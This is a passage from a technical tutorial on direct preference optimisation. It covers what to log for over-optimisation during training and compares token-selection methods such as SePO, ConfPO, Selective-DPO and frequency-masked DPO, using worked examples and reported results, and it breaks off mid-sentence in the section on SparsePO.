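Searching harder for a good response to label as chosen may not help and could do harm. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, pairing a solution that an automatic checker accepted with one that it rejected. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of pairs, but the average benchmark score went from 21.7 (standard deviation 0.5) to 20.7 (standard deviation 0.3). This may not be a real decline, but the extra pairs did not help.

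Many of the extra chosen solutions were probably wrong. Human reviewers found errors in 28% of accepted solutions when it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and in 49% when it took five to eight. Rare solutions also require larger changes to the policy. Giving a response a probability of 1/2 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.7 nats if its probability was 1/16, and none if it was already 1/2.

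These studies mostly compare finished models, so they show which pairs gave better results but not whether on-policy pairs delay the decline. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that sampled fresh responses also over-optimised, though less severely. A developer should therefore measure the whole curve, whichever source the preference test favours.

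### What to log during a run

A DPO run needs measurements from three sources: held-out preference pairs, new responses from the policy, and a trusted judge.

- **Log-probabilities of held-out pairs.** Record the chosen and rejected responses separately, since the margin hides a fall in both. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both fell sharply on test data as well, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.
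- **KL divergence.** Estimate this from new samples. Averaging log-ratios over the dataset's responses does not work, because in policy A above both log-ratios are negative although the divergence is positive.
- **Responses outside the pairs.** Track the log-probabilities of a fixed set of known bad answers, such as wrong facts or compliance with unsafe requests. Sample new responses as well, because the probability may have gone somewhere nobody thought to check.
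- **Length.** Record the average length of new responses and how much of the implicit reward it explains.
- **Trusted win rate.** Compare each checkpoint with the same baseline on the same prompts. Start early, for example after 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% of the data, because the peak can come before the first checkpoint of a normal schedule.

The invented log below shows what a decline might look like.

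| Data used | Loss | Pairs ranked correctly | Chosen log-ratio | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 61% | −1 | 3 | 45% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 66% | −6 | 12 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 70% | −20 | 35 | 47% |
| 100% | 0.54 | 73% | −45 | 80 | 39% |

The loss and the ranking accuracy are both best at the final checkpoint, but the win rate is highest at the 25% checkpoint. No single row is enough to show that the policy has over-optimised. With 256 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 9 points if the comparisons are independent, so the drop from 51% to 47% could be chance, but the drop from 51% to 39% probably is not. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 4 points.

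If the decline persists on a separate set of prompts, the developer should keep the earlier checkpoint and read the responses that have become more common since then. If these are mostly longer or more repetitive, a higher $\beta$ or a shorter run may be enough. If they contradict the chosen responses, the developer should first look for pairs whose responses are too similar, because stopping earlier would leave the cause in the data.

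## Selecting tokens with a trained scorer model

The idea of training on only some tokens comes from pretraining, the next-token training that precedes fine-tuning. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell clearly on only 26% of them. It was low from the start on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. Much of the training therefore went into tokens the model already predicted well or could not learn to predict.

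To find the useful tokens, Lin and colleagues first trained a guide model on a small set of carefully chosen text. They then gave each token a score, the excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss}(y_i) = \log\frac{P_{\text{guide}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{P_{\text{current}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

The score is high when the guide model predicts a token well and the model in training does not yet. It is near zero when both predict it equally well or equally badly. At each step, the loss included only the highest-scoring 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but all tokens stayed in the context.

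On nine mathematics tests, selection raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 21.6% with ordinary training to 38.1%. Most of this gain probably came from the carefully chosen text, which only the guide model had seen. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the guide model on the same web pages as the smaller model, and scored tokens by the guide model's loss and uncertainty, the gain on six of the tests was at most 3.3 points, compared with about 23 points when the guide model was trained on the chosen text.

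Yang and colleagues applied the idea to preference training with SePO (selective preference optimisation). To motivate the method, they had GPT-4 assign a reward to each token in 1,000 samples. In an instruction-following dataset, 35.6% of the tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the total reward. In a question-answering dataset, about half the tokens accounted for that share. The concentration is moderate, and GPT-4's token rewards are only estimates, but the result suggests that some tokens matter much less than others.

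SePO's scorer model is trained on the same kind of preference pairs as the policy, so its training data is usually no better than the policy's. This makes SePO more like the pretraining experiment with the smaller gain.

### The procedure

1. **Choose a small model that splits text into tokens exactly as the policy does.** Yang and colleagues used TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters) for policies from the LLaMA family and Pythia 1B for Pythia policies.

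2. **Fine-tune it on example answers.** This produces the small base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The paper's description of the method uses the chosen responses from the preference pairs for this step, but the experiments used UltraChat-200K, a separate dataset of conversations.

3. **Train a copy of the base model with DPO.** The copy becomes the scorer model, $\pi_{\text{score}}$, which the paper calls an oracle model. In the main experiments it learned from all 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback.

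4. **Score every token in every pair.** The score is the log-ratio of the two small models:

$$s(y_i) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{score}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

5. **Select tokens.** Keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected response.

6. **Train the policy on the selected tokens.** If $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the selected positions in the two responses, the loss for one pair is

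$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}\log\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x,y_{c,<i}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|S_r|}\sum_{i\in S_r}\log\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x,y_{r,<i})\right)$$

Here $y_{c,i}$ and $y_{r,i}$ are the $i$-th tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\beta$ (written $\gamma$ in the paper) sets the scale. The loss is the same as SimPO's, except that the averages cover only the selected tokens and there is no margin term.

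The selection depends only on the two small models, so a developer can compute it once and store it with the data. Training the policy then requires neither the scorer model nor a reference policy in memory. Yang and colleagues report up to 60% fewer GPU training hours in the abstract of their 2025 version. Leaving tokens out of the loss can explain little of this reduction by itself, because the network still has to process every token as context. A fair comparison should also include the compute used to train the scorer model and score the data.

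### One pair worked through

Suppose the chosen answer to the question about the South African president is "The president of South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa." and the rejected answer is "South Africa's current president is still Jacob Zuma." Each has ten tokens, so a selection share of 30% keeps three from each. The values below are invented, and the selected tokens are in bold.

| Chosen token | Score | Policy log-probability | Rejected token | Score | Policy log-probability |
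|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | +0.1 | −0.5 | South | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| president | 0.0 | −0.9 | Africa | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| of | 0.0 | −0.1 | 's | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| South | 0.0 | −0.1 | current | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Africa | −0.1 | 0.0 | president | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| is | +0.1 | −0.2 | is | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| **Cyril** | **+1.2** | **−1.0** | **still** | **−1.0** | **−2.0** |
| **Ram** | **+0.3** | **−0.2** | **Jacob** | **−0.5** | **−0.6** |
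| aphosa | 0.0 | 0.0 | Zuma | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| **full stop** | **+0.4** | **−0.3** | **full stop** | **−0.3** | **−0.1** |

The score of "Cyril" is +1.2 because its log-probability is, say, −1.9 under the small base model and −0.7 under the scorer model. The scores come from the small models, while the log-probabilities in the table come from the large policy, the only model the loss trains.

The selected tokens have an average log-probability of (−1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3)/3 = −0.5 in the chosen response and (−2.0 − 0.6 − 0.1)/3 = −0.9 in the rejected one. Multiplying by $\beta = 2$ gives −1.0 and −1.8, so the scaled difference is 0.8 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. If the loss used all ten tokens, the averages would be −0.33 and −0.60, the scaled difference would be 0.54, and the loss would be 0.459.

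These two losses are averages over different tokens, so the lower one does not mean that the policy is better. The gradients are more informative. For each selected token, the loss changes by $\frac{\beta}{3}\,\sigma(-0.8) = 0.21$ per unit of log-probability. With all ten tokens in the loss, it would change by $\frac{\beta}{10}\,\sigma(-0.54) = 0.07$ per unit for each token. Selection therefore concentrates training on fewer tokens and gives each a larger gradient, because the loss is divided by the number of tokens selected.

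The words "president", "South", "Africa" and "is" appear in both responses, and the loss excludes them. This should reduce gradient entanglement, which, according to the previous section, comes partly from shared words. The probabilities of unselected tokens can still change, because all token probabilities depend on the same weights.

The example also shows a drawback of selecting a fixed share of tokens. Only "still" and "Jacob" have clearly low scores in the rejected response, but SePO has to keep a third token, so it also trains the policy to make a harmless full stop less likely. In a long response with one small mistake, a share of 30% would include many harmless tokens.

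### Whether the scores find the right tokens

Preference pairs compare only whole responses, and DPO's log-ratios are one of several ways to divide a response's reward among its tokens, as the first section explained. Yang and colleagues' theorem that DPO learns a token-level reward therefore does not guarantee that the tokens with the most extreme scores have the most extreme rewards.

To see how the order can change, suppose that the small base model has written "South Africa's current president is". It continues with "still" or "now", each with probability 0.5. After "still", it writes "Jacob" with probability 0.9 and "Cyril" with probability 0.1. After "now", it always writes "Cyril". The true reward is −2 for "Jacob" and 0 for every other token. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential tilt gives the policy that DPO would ideally learn:

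| Continuation | Base model | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| still Jacob | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| still Cyril | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| now Cyril | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The probability of "still" falls from 0.50 to 0.18, a log-ratio of −1.0. The probability of "Jacob" after "still" falls from 0.90 to 0.55, a log-ratio of −0.5. If SePO could select only one token, it would choose "still", which has zero reward, and leave out "Jacob", which receives the entire penalty.

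The equation behind this appears in *From r to Q*:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = r(y_i) + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

$V$ is the expected future reward at a given point in the response, accounting for the KL penalty. In the example, $V$ is −0.5 before "still", −1.5 after it, and 0 at the end. The score of "still" is therefore 0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0, and the score of "Jacob" is −2 + 0 + 1.5 = −0.5. Yang and colleagues' proof relies on the intermediate values of $V$ cancelling in the sum, but then treats each token's log-ratio as that token's reward.

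More preference data would not settle which division is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They also explain that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Adding and subtracting values like $V$ leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants that policy, but it does matter to one who wants to rank tokens, as the example shows.

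However, the log-ratio is arguably the better score for selecting tokens. In the example, the base model becomes likely to go wrong at the token "still", so making that token less likely prevents most of the errors. A token's log-ratio shows how much the token improves or worsens the expected outcome, which could be more useful for training than knowing where the reward falls.

However, the expected outcome depends on which model continues the response. Suppose the large policy would write "Jacob" after "still" only 10% of the time. The same calculation then gives "still" a score of −0.05 and "Jacob" a score of −1.9. A small scorer model can therefore focus training on a word that causes trouble for the small model but is nearly harmless for the policy.

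Real scorer models also fit their data imperfectly. SePO scores tokens with an implicit reward, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards are sensitive to wording. A scorer model could therefore give a phrase a high score only because it is common in chosen responses.

### The pessimism theorem

Yang and colleagues' second theorem is meant to justify training the scorer model on a random subset of the preference pairs. According to the theorem, the reward learned from such a subset is pessimistic, meaning that its average over all subsets of a given size is never higher than the reward learned from the full dataset.

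The proof starts from random subsets representing the full dataset correctly on average. It assumes that the policies trained on these subsets also average out to the policy trained on all the data. Because the logarithm is concave, the average log-probability under the subset policies would then be no higher than the log-probability under the full-data policy. The assumption does not follow from unbiased sampling, because a policy trained with DPO does not change in proportion to its data.

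To illustrate the problem, suppose there are only two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Two of three annotators prefer $a$. With $\beta = 1$, the best fit doubles the odds of $a$ from 1/9 to 2/9, which raises its probability to 0.18. The implicit reward of $a$ is then $\log(0.18/0.1) = 0.60$.

Training on only two of the three labels gives three possible subsets. One contains only labels in favour of $a$, so the probability of $a$ approaches 1 and its implicit reward approaches $\log 10 = 2.30$. The other two each contain one label for $a$ and one against, so the probability stays at 0.1 and the reward is 0. On average, the probability is 0.40 and the reward is 0.77, compared with 0.18 and 0.60 when training on all three labels. The subsets therefore give an optimistic estimate of this response's reward, which contradicts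 the theorem.

SePO does not depend on the theorem being true, because it selects tokens by how their scores rank within a response, whereas the theorem concerns the rewards of whole responses. Lowering every token's score by the same amount would make the scorer more pessimistic without changing which tokens it selects. Experiments are needed to show whether a subset is large enough, and Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that it often is not.

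### Results on familiar data

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained five policies on UltraFeedback, selecting 30% of the tokens in both responses. The scorer model was trained on the same dataset, so these results do not test SePO under distribution shift. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. RRHF is an older method that trains the policy to give better-ranked responses a higher probability.

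| Policy | Start | DPO | IPO | RRHF | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 8.4% | 13.7% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 17.5% |

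SePO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all five policies. It led the next-best method by 0.5 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.6 to 1.0 points on Arena-Hard. A single lead of this size could easily be due to chance, since a win rate of 14% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chance is less likely to explain all ten leads, although the comparisons share training data and a judge.

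SePO's advantage was less consistent without the length correction. SimPO had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for TinyLLaMA-Chat (3.7% against 3.4%) and LLaMA2-Chat 7B (15.4% against 14.9%). Yang and colleagues think SePO helps prevent overlong responses because the scorer model can give a low score to the token that ends a response. If a chosen response ends badly, for example after a lot of repetition, SePO may then leave that token out of the loss, whereas SimPO always includes it. This explanation is plausible, but the win rates alone can't confirm it.

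The policies are old and small by current standards, and most of their win rates are below 15%. Yang and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test a 70-billion-parameter policy.

### How many tokens to select

Yang and colleagues selected 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the tokens, setting the share separately for chosen and rejected responses, which gave 25 combinations. For LLaMA2-Chat 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.37% to 14.8% as both shares increased from 10% to 50%, and stayed near 14.7% at higher shares. They conclude that selecting 30% of tokens is enough for TinyLLaMA-Chat and 50% for the two larger LLaMA policies.

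These results show that a developer can leave out half the tokens without losing much, but not that leaving them out improves the policy, because the win rate was about the same when nearly all of them were in the loss. At a share of 90%, SePO's loss is close to SimPO's without the margin, yet SePO's win rate was still about a point above SimPO's 13.6%. Either the excluded 10% of tokens do a surprising amount of harm, or much of SePO's lead over SimPO comes from something other than selection, such as the margin, the training settings or chance.

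For TinyLLaMA-Chat, selecting a larger share of tokens from chosen responses smoothly improved the win rate, but raising the share for rejected responses from 10% to 90% lowered it at four of the five shares tested for chosen responses. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the good tokens in rejected responses, because making those less likely does more damage than making unimportant tokens in a chosen response more likely. In the worked example, selecting more of the rejected response would eventually make "South Africa's" and "president" less likely, even though only the name is wrong.

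A developer could therefore start with 50% of the tokens in chosen responses and 30% or less in rejected ones. Trying at least one much larger share is also worthwhile, because training on nearly all the tokens is the simplest alternative to SePO. These results all come from finished runs on familiar data, so they do not show whether a small share delays over-optimisation.

### How good the scorer model has to be

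Yang and colleagues trained TinyLLaMA scorer models on random parts of UltraFeedback, averaging the results over three random samples of each size. With 70% of the pairs, LLaMA2-Chat 7B still reached a win rate of 13.66%. With much less data, the policies ended up worse than before preference training:

| Policy | Share of pairs below which SePO did harm | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
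| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 40% | 24,000 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 50% | 31,000 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 70% | 43,000 |

The harm is surprising because only the scorer model had less data, while the policy still trained on selected tokens from the whole dataset. A poor scorer model would make no difference if the choice of tokens made none, so the result is indirect evidence that the choice matters, at least in the sense that a bad choice can do great harm. It does not show that a good scorer model does better than chance. A developer would need a random-mask control to test that, training the policy in the same way on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

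Yang and colleagues think that the thresholds rise with policy size because stronger policies need better tokens to learn from. A simpler possible explanation is that the larger policies, which started with higher win rates, could have ended up below their starting point even with the same quality of training. Either way, the practical advice is to train the scorer model on all available pairs, which takes relatively little compute because the model is small.

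The size of the scorer model matters too. With Pythia 6.9B as the policy, which started at 5.0% and reached 12.8% with DPO, the win rates were as follows:

| Scorer model | Win rate of Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 5.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 13.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 14.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.8% |

Selecting tokens with the smallest scorer model removed nearly all the benefit of preference training. Training with the 410-million-parameter scorer matched DPO, although the policy had 16.8 times as many parameters as the scorer. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), which scores tokens by comparing the policy with a reference model, also reports that token scoring improves with stronger reference models.

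Yang and colleagues present this as a form of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. However, the dataset's labels still determine which response is better, and the scorer model determines only which tokens the policy learns from. The experiment therefore does not show that a small model could replace the labels.

The distribution of scores may help identify a poor scorer model before any policy training. When Yang and colleagues scored 5,000 responses, the larger scorer models gave more tokens very high or very low scores. The scores from the small models were closer to a bell curve, with most tokens scoring about the same, so small errors could change which tokens were selected. The spread of scores is only a first check, because a scorer model can give very high or very low scores to the wrong tokens.

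Other useful checks are measuring how often the scorer model ranks held-out pairs correctly and reading the selected tokens in a few dozen of those pairs. If most of these tokens are punctuation or stock phrases, a larger scorer model or more data is probably necessary. Training two scorer models with different random seeds would show how stable the selection is. If the two models select very different tokens, the selection depends largely on noise.

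A developer also needs a suitable small model. Yang and colleagues always used a scorer model with the same vocabulary and tokeniser as the policy, because otherwise the tokens do not line up, and they call this a significant limitation. A developer with no smaller model that shares the policy's tokeniser would have to map scores from one tokenisation to another. ConfPO, from Yoon and colleagues, avoids this problem by selecting tokens according to the policy's own confidence.

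### Weaker results in mathematics and coding

Yang and colleagues also compared the methods by MT-Bench category. SePO scored best in 70% of the comparisons on writing, role-play, general knowledge and similar tasks, but in only 40% of those on mathematics and coding. They attribute this difference to the continuous chain of reasoning that mathematics and coding solutions depend on, which training on selected tokens interrupts. The other methods let the policy learn the whole chain.

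The separate scores only partly fit this explanation. SePO was clearly best for one of the five policies in mathematics, but in coding it was clearly best for three and tied for first on a fourth. If gaps in the reasoning were the main problem, coding should have suffered too. The evidence is also limited, because MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category and no policy scored above 4.3 out of 10 in mathematics or coding.

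Selective pretraining gives another reason for doubt, since Lin and colleagues left out 30% to 40% of the tokens and saw large improvements in mathematics. But their guide model was trained on good mathematical text, and SePO leaves out 70% of the tokens. The cause could therefore be that SePO selects fewer tokens, or that its scorer model can't detect which step of a solution is wrong. UltraFeedback consists mainly of general instructions, so a scorer model trained on it may have learned little about mathematical errors.

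These explanations call for different remedies. If the share of selected tokens is too small, raising it to 60% or 70% should help even with the same scorer model. If the scorer model is the problem, it should be trained on preference pairs from mathematics. Ideally, the rejected solutions would contain known errors, so that the developer can check whether the lowest-scoring tokens fall on the faulty step. Until someone runs these tests, training on all the tokens is the safer default for mathematics.

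## Selecting tokens without a scorer model

SePO needs a suitable scorer model, but other methods choose or weight tokens without training one. They use quantities that preference training already computes, or counts of how often each token occurs. Some add almost no computation to training. But each relies on an assumption about which tokens account for the preference, and some of these assumptions contradict one another.

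### ConfPO: keep the improbable tokens

ConfPO, from Yoon and colleagues, keeps the tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the policy on both responses, as SimPO does, and record the probability of every token.
2. Average the probabilities within each response, which gives one threshold for the chosen response and another for the rejected one.
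3. Keep the positions where the probability is no higher than the threshold. Call these positions $S_c$ and $S_r$.
4. Compute SimPO's loss over those positions only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ConfPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}\log\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x,y_{c,<i}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|S_r|}\sum_{i\in S_r}\log\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x,y_{r,<i}) \;-\; \gamma\right)$$

ConfPO needs no other model and no extra pass through the network, so it takes the same amount of compute as SimPO. The developer doesn't set the share of tokens to select either. Most tokens have a probability near 1 and a minority have a low one, which pulls the average below the median, so fewer than half the tokens fall below the average and are selected. In the experiments, the share began at about 40% and rose to 45% for Mistral 7B and 49% for Llama 3 8B.

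The argument for the rule is based on gradient size. Yoon and colleagues found that a small number of tokens in each response had much larger gradients than the rest, and that these were mostly improbable. The output layer explains much of this. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the model's output scores has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. That is at most 0.014 for a token with probability 0.99, but at least 0.7 for one with probability 0.3.

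A large gradient shows only that the policy did not predict the token, which could be a decisive name or an unusual phrasing. Yoon and colleagues therefore also trained SimPO on three sets of tokens: those above the average probability, those below it, and all of them. In each case the policy learned to rank the training pairs by the tokens it was trained on. But training on the above-average tokens improved the win rate little or not at all, and training on the below-average tokens gave a higher win rate than training on the full set.

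| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | ConfPO | Raw win rate, SimPO | ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 27.1% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 26.7% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.0% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 38.4% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 27.0% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 49.1% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

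ConfPO led on every measure, but its leads in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 were only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The Arena-Hard results are harder to judge because Yoon and colleagues report the same confidence interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, for ConfPO on all four models, although three of the win rates lie outside it.

The two base models trained on UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs, while the Instruct models trained on pairs of their own responses. ConfPO's lead was not consistently larger with either kind of data. On Llama 3 8B base, the raw win rate rose by 7.0 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.3, because ConfPO's responses became about 50% longer than SimPO's. Leaving out the predictable tokens did not stop the policy from learning to write longer responses.

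The same selection works with DPO's log-ratios. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral 7B base and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama 3 8B base. Part of this gain may come from differences in training, since the DPO figures are for models that Meng and colleagues had trained and published. The choice of threshold seems to matter little, as a fixed threshold of 0.6 and a geometric average both beat SimPO by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

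Because ConfPO repeats the selection at every step, training also changes which tokens it selects. Selected tokens in the chosen response become more probable, and they drop out of the loss once their probability rises above the average. Selected tokens in the rejected response become less probable, so they tend to stay selected. The rule therefore does not limit how far their probability falls, and over-optimisation could still make harmless words in the rejected response less and less likely.

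### Selective-DPO: keep the tokens on which the policy lags behind

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, from July 2025, scores tokens by how much the policy's log-probability differs from the reference model's:

$$s(y_i) = \pm\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) - \log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

Selective-DPO scores each token by the reference model's log-probability minus the policy's, and flips the sign for tokens in the rejected response. For chosen tokens, this score is the excess loss that Lin and colleagues used in pretraining. A rejected token scores highly when the policy still gives it more probability than the reference model does. Selective-DPO keeps the top-scoring 40% of tokens and sums DPO's log-ratios over them.

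This score cannot work with DPO's usual reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy being trained, because the two are identical at the first step and every token scores zero. The reference model has to be better trained than the policy, and in practice it serves as a scorer model. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for two policies that the paper does not name.

| Policy | DPO | Selective-DPO, same-size reference | Distillation from a larger model | Selective-DPO, larger reference |
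|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| 3B | 16.6% | 17.9% | 24.7% | 26.9% |

With a reference model the same size as the policy, Selective-DPO beat DPO by just over one point. The large gains came with references of 10 and 33 billion parameters, but distillation from models of those sizes achieved most of the same gains without selecting tokens. Selection itself seems to add about two points here, and the developer has to run a reference model 11 to 20 times the size of the policy on every pair.

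For the smaller policy with the 10-billion-parameter reference, the win rate was highest, at 22.5%, with 40% of tokens selected, compared with 18.7% at 20%, 20.9% at 60% and 19.3% at 80%. The paper also reports, without figures, that scores fell on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. A developer who tries Selective-DPO should therefore include such a test.

### Frequency-hard DPO: drop the most common tokens

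Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on any model's probabilities:

1. Count every token type (each distinct entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary) across both responses in the first 4,000 training pairs.
2. Put every type that makes up more than 0.2% of all the tokens into a set $H$.
3. Train with DPO, but leave the types in $H$ out of both sums:

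$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FH}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\!\!\sum_{i:\,y_{c,i}\notin H}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x,y_{c,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,i}\mid x,y_{c,<i})} \;-\; \beta\!\!\sum_{i:\,y_{r,i}\notin H}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x,y_{r,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,i}\mid x,y_{r,<i})}\right)$$

The only extra computation is a single count before training. For Llama 3, $H$ contains about 50 types, mostly words such as "the", "and" and "is", punctuation, line breaks and formatting marks. On held-out pairs, these types made up 36% of all tokens and 47% of the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses. This leaves about 64% of tokens selected, a larger share than in ConfPO or SePO.

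The reasoning is that tokens common to both responses cannot explain why one is better, and that they add to gradient entanglement. Saini and colleagues tested the first claim by editing responses and using PairRM to pick the better one in each pair. With the full responses, PairRM's choice matched the human label 67.8% of the time. This fell to 61.4% when the common tokens were deleted, and to 51.7%, close to chance, when only the common tokens were kept. Deleting the same number of random tokens reduced it to 56.7%, so the common tokens seem to carry less information about the preference than average tokens. However, PairRM may be less reliable on the edited responses because they are not normal text.

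For training, each policy generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Frequency-hard DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from DPO's 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively.

These gains depend heavily on the threshold, as the results for Llama 3 show:

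| Frequency threshold | Types masked | Mean reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0 | 2.15 | 50.43% |
| 0.413% | about 25 | 1.65 | 48.15% |
| 0.200% | about 50 | 2.20 | 53.06% |
| 0.084% | about 100 | 1.44 | 42.70% |

Masking about 25 or 100 types was worse than masking none. If common tokens only added noise, masking the 25 most common ones should have brought part of the benefit. The result for 100 types is just as puzzling, because in a separate test masking 50 types of medium frequency was only 0.7 points worse than DPO.

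The cause could be an interaction between the masked types, or large variation between training runs. Several runs at each threshold would help tell these apart. Until then, a developer should not assume that 0.2% suits another model or dataset, and should compare at least three thresholds on prompts not used in the final test.

The contents of the mask also depend on the data. The list for Llama 3 includes the digits 1, 2 and 3, which can be the whole answer to a mathematics problem. It also includes the marker that ends a response, which occurs once per response and so exceeds 0.2% of tokens whenever responses average fewer than 500 tokens. With that marker masked, the loss no longer directly trains the policy on when to stop. A developer can read the list in a minute and restore to the loss any token type that matters for the task.

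### One pair under three rules

Suppose the chosen answer to the question about the South African president is "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa." and the rejected answer is "The president is still Jacob Zuma." The policy probabilities and SePO scorer model scores in the table are invented. SePO selects 30% of the tokens, which is about two of the seven in each response.

| Response | Token | Probability | SePO score | ConfPO | Frequency mask | SePO |
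|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The | 0.55 | 0.0 | keep | | |
| | president | 0.65 | +0.1 | keep | keep | |
| | is | 0.90 | 0.0 | | | |
| | Cyril | 0.30 | +1.0 | keep | keep | keep |
| | Ram | 0.85 | +0.3 | | keep | keep |
| | aphosa | 0.99 | 0.0 | | keep | |
| | full stop | 0.80 | +0.2 | | | |
| Rejected | The | 0.55 | 0.0 | keep | | |
| | president | 0.65 | +0.1 | | keep | |
| | is | 0.90 | 0.0 | | | |
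| | still | 0.05 | −1.0 | keep | keep | keep |
| | Jacob | 0.40 | −0.4 | keep | keep | keep |
| | Zuma | 0.95 | 0.0 | | keep | |
| | full stop | 0.80 | −0.2 | | | |

All three rules keep "Cyril", "still" and "Jacob", but they differ on most of the other tokens. The frequency mask keeps "aphosa" and "Zuma". These tokens have small gradients because they are nearly certain given the first part of the name. ConfPO keeps "The" because the policy could have opened the answer in several ways.

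ConfPO also treats "president" differently in the two responses. Its threshold is the average token probability, which is 0.72 in the chosen response and 0.61 in the rejected one, so "president", with a probability of 0.65, is selected only in the chosen response. In DPO the shared opening would have no effect because, as *TAB-PO* (2026) explains, identical tokens after identical text have identical gradients, which cancel. ConfPO keeps only one of the two gradients for "president", so the update makes the word more likely even though it has nothing to do with the preference.

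The rules can also disagree about the token that makes an answer wrong. Yoon and colleagues illustrate ConfPO with a prompt to sort five numbers in descending order and give the first. The rejected answer ends with "1" instead of "99". ConfPO keeps the "1" in the loss because the policy gave it a low probability. A frequency mask that includes the digits from the Llama 3 list would leave it out.

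### SparsePO: learn the mask during training

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, let a small network decide how much each token counts. The network reads the reference model's hidden states at each position, computes a weighted sum for every layer, and combines the layers into one number. A ReLU function turns negative results into zero, so some tokens drop out completely. Training adjusts this network together with the policy, using the loss

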